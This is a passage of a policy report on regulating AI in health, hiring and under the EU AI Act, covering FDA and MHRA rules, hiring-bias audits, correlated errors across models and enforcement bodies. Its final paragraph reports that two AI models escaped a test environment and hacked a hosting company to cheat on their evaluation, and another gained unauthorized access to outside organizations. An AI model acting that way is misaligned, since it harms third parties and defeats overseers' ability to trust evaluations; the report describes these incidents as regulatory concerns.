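The trial also does not prove that only a sector-organized body can do this work. University researchers ran it, and AISI used human participants in its own study of virus protocols. But the trial needed seven doctors to write and score the scenarios, and the possible responses matched British health services. A hazard team could hire doctors, but it would then be doing much of a health evaluator's job.

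### New rules, and an unanswered question

The FDA revised two guidance documents on January 6, 2026. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, presented them as promoting AI innovation. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also call it unusual that the agency skipped public comment for changes of this size.

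The first document covers decision support software. The FDA will now ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment recommendation, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The second document covers wellness products. The FDA will pay less attention to those that measure things like blood pressure. Their makers still have to avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management, as ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the decision support changes were not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

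In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It proposed judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. Software that offers general information about colds would rank low on both, while software that changes an insulin dose by itself would rank high.

Makers would test devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, starting with benchmarks of medical knowledge and safe behavior, then confirming the results in more realistic conditions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists options for this, including running a device alongside normal care, testing it with standardized patients, and conducting prospective studies. The Oxford trial is a good reason to test beyond benchmarks.

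Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA would evaluate the "final user-facing device" and not the underlying model on its own. AISI, by contrast, usually tests the model.

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not settle which generative products count as devices, as Covington notes. The paper is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to keep tools that do not meet the legal definition of a device out of the framework.

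Consumer chatbots, the largest case left open, do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. By 2024, one in six American adults was asking them about health at least monthly, according to a poll cited by Bean and colleagues. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and described it as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That wording closely follows the legal test, but it doesn't stop a user from uploading a blood result and asking what is wrong.

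Mental health is a harder case. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. A regulator could treat such a claim in an advertisement as a statement of the maker's intent, but it is less clear whether it could do the same when the model generated the claim.

Britain may go further. The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the commission reported a year later. It proposed letting new models into use in stages, first under close supervision, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). It also recommended continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that these powers would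 include fines, and that the commission wants to update the definition of a medical device. The commission was also concerned that many makers put their own AI products in the lowest risk class, which leaves regulators knowing little about the risks.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The effect on consumer chatbots depends largely on how the government rewrites the definition. The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body, had told the commission that AI sold directly to consumers was part of a regulatory "blind spot".

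### Could a health regulator keep up with the updates?

One objection to bringing general-purpose chatbots under medical regulation in Britain or the United States is that developers release new models every few weeks, and a health regulator could not retest each one.

Time would be a bigger obstacle than money to repeating the Oxford study for every chatbot update. The researchers paid each person £2.25, or about £3,000 in total, and tested each model with roughly 330 people. If ten chatbots were each updated every two months, testing all 60 updates this way would take about 20,000 people a year and £45,000 in payments. Doctors, staff and new scenarios would cost far more. Collecting the data alone took nearly eight weeks, and at that pace each result would arrive at about the same time as the next update.

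Medical regulators usually require manufacturers to test their own products, and then review the evidence. A chatbot developer legally required to run user trials could do so before release, as drug companies do, although this might delay some updates. Change control plans could limit the work by separating minor updates from those that need a new trial.

A company that builds a medical device on another developer's model has less control because the model may change without the company's knowledge. The FDA has therefore asked how contracts and technical controls could help. The company could keep using one fixed version until it has tested the next, but only while the developer still offers the old one.

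The FDA has also suggested that model developers voluntarily file confidential information with it once, so that many device makers can cite the same file. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to how a manufacturer of drug capsules can show the FDA its ingredients without revealing them to the drug company. The file would save repeated work, much as a central hazard test does. It would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

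A central evaluator could make the job easier by running quick medical tests on every update. These would catch a model that could no longer recognize meningitis, but might miss one that had become worse at asking users about a stiff neck, because exam scores in the Oxford trial were only weakly linked to results with people. Regulators would therefore still need user trials, at least for major updates and a sample of the others.

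Medical regulators would also need reports of harm, which are easiest to get for products they already regulate. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no duty under device law to look for injuries or report them. When a patient is treated too late, the doctor may never learn that a chatbot had advised waiting.

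## Employment law and AI hiring tools

Rejected job applicants rarely learn why they were rejected or whether a program contributed to the decision. Regulators therefore look for unfairness by comparing how often an employer selects people from different groups. In the United States, the main federal regulator is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination in every industry, including banks and hospitals.

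### Selection rates and the impact ratio

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can break the law with a rule that excludes one group more than another, even if it did not intend to. The doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, which excluded more Black applicants, and the Supreme Court found that neither requirement had much to do with the jobs. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a case:

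1. The applicant shows that a particular practice, such as a test, causes the disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

The usual statistic for the first step is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

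Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 30 of the men and 18 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is generally treated as evidence of disparate impact. The tool would have had to pass 24 women to reach 0.8.

A low ratio does not by itself show that a tool is unlawful, because the employer may be able to justify using it. The ratio is also unreliable when few people apply. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool passes three men and two women, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.67, but passing one more woman would have raised it to 1.

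An investigator can calculate the ratio without access to the model, and the method works equally well for a language model and a paper exam. But it requires records of applicants' race and sex, and it usually reveals a problem only after the tool has rejected people.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, made this calculation compulsory for automated tools that help choose whom to hire or promote. An employer or employment agency may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

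The city's rules call for "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). The city does not do the audits itself; in practice, the employer or the tool's vendor hires a private firm. The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median.

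*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that Local Law 144 does not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, or how an auditor should interpret the results. The law does not require the audit to cover age or disability. It also sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied, though the published ratio may give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit under another law.

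The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

### Who complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because an employer that does not use a covered tool has nothing to publish. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes. An employer that treats a tool's score as just one factor among several can conclude that it is exempt. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that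 is ignoring the law.

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found only one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement from the comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Inspectors most need to find these employers. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

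The law thus depends on employers to report that they use a tool, much as AISI depends on developers to hand over their models. The city, however, could demand the information. A public register of hiring tools that names each tool's underlying model would give inspectors a list to start from.

### The federal government gives up disparate impact

In 2023 the EEOC published guidance on applying the impact ratio to hiring software, warning employers that they could be liable for a tool even if a vendor had built it. The agency removed the guidance from its website in January 2025, soon after President Trump took office, but the underlying law stayed the same. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued the guidance, argues that the legal test of whether a tool measures what the job requires still suits any screening tool (Burrows, *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment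 in the Digital Age*, 2026).

An executive order in April 2025 sought to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" as far as possible, according to McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025). On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of the doctrine, including the 1978 guidelines, was unconstitutional.

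The opinion's main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start choosing people by race to even out those results. It cites New Haven, whose fire department threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was illegal. The opinion would make disparate-impact cases much harder to win, because it presumes that hiring tests are job-related and requires the applicant to prove both that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. An applicant rejected by software would struggle to prove either, since the evidence is inside the vendor's system.

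The concern about quotas is reasonable, but employers that use hiring software have another option. Before anyone applies, the vendor can test whether its tool penalizes an irrelevant detail, and remove that detail without choosing anyone by race. The opinion leaves little room for this either, because it treats even neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, a company that adjusts a hiring model because an evaluator's audit found a racial gap could be breaking the law.

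The opinion does not amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. It expressly does not address age discrimination. But federal agencies have followed it. The government's personnel office dropped the 1978 guidelines from its hiring rules in July. In October the EEOC sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November that would take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reported.

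Some of the data may remain available. In June the White House extended until 2029 the requirement to keep records of applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. A month later the EEOC proposed to end the workforce reports that employers file with it. Employers would still have the numbers to calculate an impact ratio, but the EEOC would have less data to compare them with.

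### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley filed suit in a federal court in California against Workday, which sells personnel systems, rather than against the employers he had applied to. He says Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). The next year, the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

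In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability. The court has scheduled a hearing on that request for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

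Workday opposed the classes on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age group. In its argument, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

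If that is right, two employers that both use Workday may be using quite different tools. Different vendors may also have built their products on the same general-purpose model. A regulator that wants to know how many employers share a fault therefore needs to know more than which vendor each employer uses.

More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, so a ruling against the company could change hiring at many of them at once, which Local Law 144 cannot do. But the case has taken almost four years so far, and the court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

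### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado came close to organizing AI regulation around the hazard of discrimination. Its 2024 AI Act covered important decisions about people in several fields, including jobs, loans, housing and health care, and placed duties on both the developers of AI systems and those who used them. The state repealed and replaced the act on May 14, 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

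The new law, SB 26-189, applies from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that it is narrower than the old one. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), it moves the focus from the technology to the outcomes of its use. The state attorney general published draft rules in October, which include human review requirements, and held a hearing on them later that month.

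The attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise is not binding and wants at least a year's delay (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). The policy also has a drawback for applicants, because bias in a model is seldom intentional and so the most common fault in hiring software could be a low priority.

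### When every employer rejects the same person

All of these rules apply to one employer or one product at a time, so they can miss correlated error, in which several tools make the same mistakes about the same people.

If ten employers each used a tool that passes 30% of men and 18% of women, and the tools decided independently, the chance that all ten would reject a given man would be 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. If all ten ran the same model in the same way, they would all make the same decision about him, so the chance would be 70%.

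| | Impact ratio at each employer | Men rejected by all ten | Women rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tools | 0.6 | 3% | 14% |
| Ten copies of one tool | 0.6 | 70% | 82% |

Most real cases fall between independent and identical decisions. If two employers each reject a share r of applicants, the chance that both reject a given applicant is r² + ρr(1 − r), where ρ is the correlation between their decisions, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If each employer rejects 70% of applicants, that chance is 49% when ρ is 0, 59.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 70% when ρ is 1.

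Both rows of the table have the same impact ratio, so an audit of each employer could not distinguish the two cases. Ten employers with perfect ratios of 1 might all be rejecting the same people. A model that marks down applicants for gaps in their résumés, for example, could shut someone out of much of the job market without treating any legally protected group worse.

Some agreement between hiring tools is desirable, since good tools should all recognize when an applicant lacks a necessary skill. But Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's 2021 theory of "algorithmic monoculture" suggests that too much agreement can hurt employers. If two employers use the same model, the second gets no independent assessment of the applicants the first overlooked. Together they may hire worse staff than if each had used its own method, even if the shared model is more accurate than either method.

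### An experiment with ten models

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, measured how often language models from ten companies reject the same applicants. They invented job openings in 76 mostly graduate occupations, using patterns from real advertisements and career profiles. For each opening they showed a model two candidates and asked which to call for an interview. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and repeated every comparison 20 times, swapping the candidates' order halfway through. Each model made 121,600 choices.

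The researchers tested a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and a post-trained version, which was trained further to follow instructions and is the kind employers would use. They counted a candidate as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

| Share of candidates excluded | Base models | Post-trained models |
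|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least affected demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most affected demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

For comparison, if ten models had decided by coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have been rejected by at least nine of them. The increase after post-training came mainly from models agreeing more about qualifications, which is partly an improvement. The differences between groups came from bias, mostly age bias. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favorable to older candidates, and the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

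New York's audits don't have to report results by age, so they could miss the clearest bias in this experiment. A federal court may consider age bias sooner, because 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim against Workday.

The percentages probably do not describe real hiring. The models received short profiles instead of full résumés, all of them got the same instructions, and each was small enough to run on one chip. Ten models also evaluated each person for the same job, whereas a real applicant applies for different jobs against different competitors.

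Other research suggests that the agreement probably isn't peculiar to this setup. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. So employers cannot rely on better models or different vendors to solve the problem.

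### A hazard team for discrimination

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart lists employment discrimination as a hazard. AISI's societal resilience team, which studies the effects of widespread AI use, comes closest to covering correlated error. Yet a central evaluator is well suited to studying correlated error, because detecting it requires comparing many models or many employers. Bone and colleagues argue that individual firms can hardly identify it and that central regulators should use standardized audits to measure how correlated firms' biases are.

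A team covering discrimination in every sector could run paired applications for jobs, loans and tenancies through each new model and record which people the models reject in common. The computing would be affordable, since the final run of the hiring experiment took about 24 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost less than $100 at the prices in AISI's protein study. The team could also look for discrimination in activities that no regulator is examining. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that audits and laws concentrate on specified uses such as hiring, and samples everyday activities instead.

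The team would still need sector regulators to find out who uses which model and to judge what counts as unfair in each sector. Ten models that reject the same person do little harm if only one employer uses them, and an employment regulator is better placed to demand a list of who uses each model. A hiring tool that marks someone down for being 60 is probably illegal, but a medical tool that ignored a patient's age would be dangerous.

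No American agency is an obvious host for such a team now. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers in many industries, might have been a candidate, but in August 2026 it gave up disparate-impact cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission would be a more natural host because it already enforces equality law at work, in housing and in services, though it would need technical staff and access to models.

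## The EU AI Act, which uses both structures

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both sector-organized and hazard-organized regulators. It assigns general-purpose models and the products built on them to different regulators. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models. Authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the act's term for products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

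The EU amended the act in July 2026 after a long argument about which regulator should oversee which products. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on models a few days later, on August 2.

### Products for national authorities, models for Brussels

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, calls this a hybrid model. On the national side, the act sorts AI systems by how risky their use is. It bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, requires disclosure that AI is involved in some others, and leaves the rest alone. Some high-risk systems are safety parts of products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are used for purposes the act lists as sensitive, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing.

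Each member state appoints one or more market surveillance authorities to check AI systems once they are on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can examine a company's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines, and they must accept complaints from anyone. Many are existing regulators of a product or an activity. Financial supervisors are responsible for AI that banks and insurers use to provide financial services, so a central bank may check a lender's credit-scoring program. Equality bodies can get documents about an AI system from the market surveillance authority when they need them for their own work.

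The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model is classed as posing "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it and assess and reduce the risks. A model is classed this way if it reaches a set level of capability or if the Commission designates it.

### Four named hazards

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. It names four systemic risks that every developer of such a model should assess:

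- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control
- cyber offense
- harmful manipulation

Just before enforcement began, the Commission listed the same four risks in a statement that Fortune (2026) quoted. They largely match four of AISI's six research domains. AISI's other two, criminal misuse and societal resilience, have no direct equivalent on the list, which also omits discrimination. But the list is a minimum. Developers that sign the code must also look for other systemic risks, and the act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights.

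A developer that does not sign must still meet the act's requirements in some other way, and the AI Office can check that it does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the steps. The AI Office first requests information, and a company that ignores the request or gives misleading answers can be fined. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model and, unlike AISI, has the right to demand access to it, including the source code.

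The Commission can also restrict access to a model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

A scientific panel of up to 60 experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. The experts must be independent of AI developers, and most must come from the EU or its close partners, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. The panel also advises national authorities on request, though they may have to pay. A labor inspectorate in a small country could therefore consult the same experts as the AI Office, which is one of the few ways the two halves of the system can share technical knowledge.

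The AI Office has much more power than AISI but fewer people to test models. In June 2026, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The unit in charge of the new powers had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps with some of the work, and Anthropic has offered it access to Claude Mythos.

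### Counting the national authorities

The national side has the opposite problem. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, reports 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights in addition to the roughly 2,000 authorities. CMS worries that each of them may interpret the same rules differently.

The firm reaches 2,000 by including the authorities for 38 product categories, from medical devices and lifts to crystal glass and tobacco. These authorities include a recycling agency in Greece and a regional inspectorate in Madeira, which will probably see few high-risk AI systems. Far fewer authorities are likely to work on AI regularly. Ireland has appointed 15, and a Dutch draft law proposes ten. If every member state appointed 15, the EU would have about 400, which is still many to keep consistent.

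CMS does not think a single AI regulator could replace sector regulators. It argues that nobody can now regulate banking without regulating how banks use AI, and that the same is true of other sectors. The act deals with some disagreements by letting the Commission or another member state object when a national authority acts against a product. The Commission then decides whether the action was justified.

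Many states missed the August 2, 2025 deadline for appointing anyone. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 states. Three of those eight were still waiting for final national approval.

The delay was somewhat less severe than the Commission's list suggested. By June 17, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the act, nine states had appointed both authorities the act requires, one for market surveillance and one to approve the organizations that test products before sale. Four of the nine (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) had been missing from the Commission's list. Another 12 states had made some progress, and six had not appointed any authority.

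Member states have chosen different designs. Cyprus gave all the responsibilities to its communications regulator, while Italy put its cybersecurity agency in charge of market surveillance. Poland's parliament has been considering a new AI commission.

Ireland chose a sector-based design with a central coordinator. Its 2025 regulations, Statutory Instrument No. 366, made 15 existing bodies responsible for market surveillance. The Commission lists the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment as the point of contact, but a new National AI Office was due to take over that role by August 2, 2026 and coordinate the 15 bodies. Each regulator keeps its sector, so people who know medicine still judge medical products. The coordinator gives the EU's AI Office and the public one place to send a finding or complaint, even if they don't know which of the 15 bodies should handle it.

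This matters more in Ireland than in most countries because many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin. When the AI Office asks a company for information about a product the Office supervises, it must send a copy of the request to the authority in the state where the company or its representative is based. But a coordinator does not give 15 regulators the skill to evaluate AI, so they would have to hire specialists, share them, or ask the scientific panel for help.

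### Machinery moves, medical devices stay

The 2026 amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They delayed the requirements for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

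Negotiators had expected a deal in April, but they disagreed about products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq. For example, the maker of an industrial robot already had to prove it safe under machinery law, and the AI Act would have added requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for all such products into their sector laws, but the compromise moved only those for machinery. The Commission must now write AI requirements into machinery law, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and apply them by August 2, 2028. Parliament approved the compromise by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial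 intelligence* (2026).

Medical devices, lifts and toys remain under both the AI Act and their own sector laws. For these products, the Commission can limit an AI Act requirement if the sector law already gives equal or better protection. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify when this applies.

Industry groups had campaigned against what they called double assessment. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE said that the machinery change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. It complained that medical device makers, 95% of them small or growing companies, had been "left behind". The €600,000 figure is a maximum based on another industry group's report, so a typical saving may be much lower.

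The phrase "double assessment" is also somewhat misleading, because a medical device maker has to meet two sets of requirements, which costs money, but goes through only one approval procedure. Under the final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the sector's usual assessment also covers the AI requirements. A testing organization already approved for medical devices can check both, at least for the first 18 months, before it has to apply for separate approval under the AI Act.

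Lawmakers argue for keeping both sets of rules because the AI Act covers problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behavior, that product laws may not address. For example, a scanner could be approved as a medical device without anyone noticing that its software works less well for patients unlike those in its training data. A good medical regulator would check for this, but the AI Act requires the check in every product sector, including those whose regulators have little experience with software.

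The sector approach has its own drawbacks. AI requirements for machinery will now be in a separate law, which the Commission will have to update as AI changes. If all the other product laws had moved too, the Commission would have had to keep a dozen versions of the requirements up to date. On the other hand, a machinery inspector can look at the robot's arm, brakes and software together, and judge whether a mistake by the software could hurt anyone.

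If this argument applies to machinery, it seems it should also apply to medical devices, whose regulators are used to judging clinical evidence. The decision to treat the two differently may owe more to bargaining than to principle. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German workplace safety organization, notes that the machinery proposal came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

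### The AI Office takes over some products

The omnibus also made the AI Office the only authority that can enforce the AI Act against the provider of a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The Office has the same exclusive role for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

The lawmakers left some systems with national authorities where there is "specific sectoral supervision". For systems built on a company's own model, the exceptions are:

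- products that have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- systems that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide, within limits
- systems for the administration of justice

If a model developer sells a symptom checker that counts as a medical device, the national authority for medical devices supervises the product. The exception for finance is narrower because it covers systems that financial institutions provide, not every system they use. The AI Office would apparently supervise a credit-scoring tool that a model developer built on its own model and sold to banks, while the financial supervisor would check how each bank used it.

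The rule lets a single regulator investigate a model and a product together when one company makes both and holds most of the evidence about them. National authorities would otherwise have to study a frontier model that most of them lack the staff to test. But the AI Office then has to judge how products work in fields where it has no particular experience, such as hiring.

### One hiring assistant, two sellers

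Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model and uses it to build an assistant that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. An Irish supermarket chain buys the assistant. A German software firm licenses the same model and sells an almost identical assistant to a rival chain. Hiring is a high-risk use, so both assistants will have to meet the same requirements from December 2027. Each seller can assess its own product, because the act requires outside assessment for few of the high-risk uses on its list.

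| What needs checking | Sold by the model's developer | Sold by the German firm |
|---|---|---|
| The model | AI Office | AI Office |
| The seller of the assistant | AI Office | National authority |
| The supermarket's use of it | Irish authority | Irish authority |

Suppose both assistants mark down applicants who have taken time off to care for children, and a rejected applicant complains to the Irish authority responsible for hiring tools. The authority can find out how the supermarket used the assistant, for instance whether a manager ever looked at the candidates ranked near the bottom.

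If the American developer sold the assistant, the Irish authority cannot fine the developer or order it to fix the product. It can send a request to the AI Office through Ireland's point of contact, giving the facts and the rules it thinks the developer has broken. The AI Office must reply within four months, but it only has to say whether it will act and, if not, why. The applicant can also complain to the AI Office directly.

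Under this formal hand-over route, a national authority that finds a problem with a product in use refers it to the regulator that can compel the developer to change the product. The routes in Britain and the United States run in the opposite direction. Having a deadline is better than relying on personal contacts, but four months is a long wait when the assistant may be ranking applicants every day. The route also needs a working point of contact in each country, and many states were slow to appoint one.

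If the German firm sold the assistant, national authorities can themselves act against the firm. They might order it to correct the ranking or stop selling the product. But if the bias comes from the model, the German firm may be unable to remove it, and the national authorities have no power over the model's developer.

The omnibus helps the German firm a little by requiring the firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

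If ten firms in ten countries sold hiring assistants built on the same biased model, ten national authorities might each investigate one of them without noticing the common cause. The AI Office is the obvious body to notice it, because it supervises the model. But bias in hiring is not among the Office's named hazards, so it would depend on complaints, reports from the authorities, or a developer that had identified the problem as a further systemic risk.

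The assistants in this example are nearly the same and do the same harm, but who regulates each one depends on who owns its seller. Lawmakers closed the most obvious loophole by counting companies in the same group as one, so a developer cannot change its regulator by setting up a subsidiary. It could still change its regulator by licensing the model to an independent firm.

A third employer might ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants instead of buying a hiring product. This is a high-risk use, so the employer can take on a provider's legal duties, including showing that the system is suitable. The developer would normally have to help with documents and access, but not if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. As with medical chatbots and the intended-use test, a sentence in the developer's terms can shift much of the responsibility to an employer that knows far less about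 the model.

These high-risk requirements cannot help an applicant before December 2027. An assistant already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers replace their models often, so many assistants may lose the exemption fairly soon, but switching to a newer model may not always count as a significant change.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The rules on models are already in force, so the AI Office has started work, while much of the national system has not. On August 24, 2026, the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, Mätzler reports. It asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about their safety duties. On September 1, the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests, which are a preliminary step to any formal investigation, according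 to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The AI Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it set up a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Complaints and whistleblower reports can reveal risks that a test of a finished model could miss. For example, an employee may know that a company skipped a safety check, even if the model later performs well.

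Its first hard case began in July, before its powers took effect. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) wrote that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by July 31.

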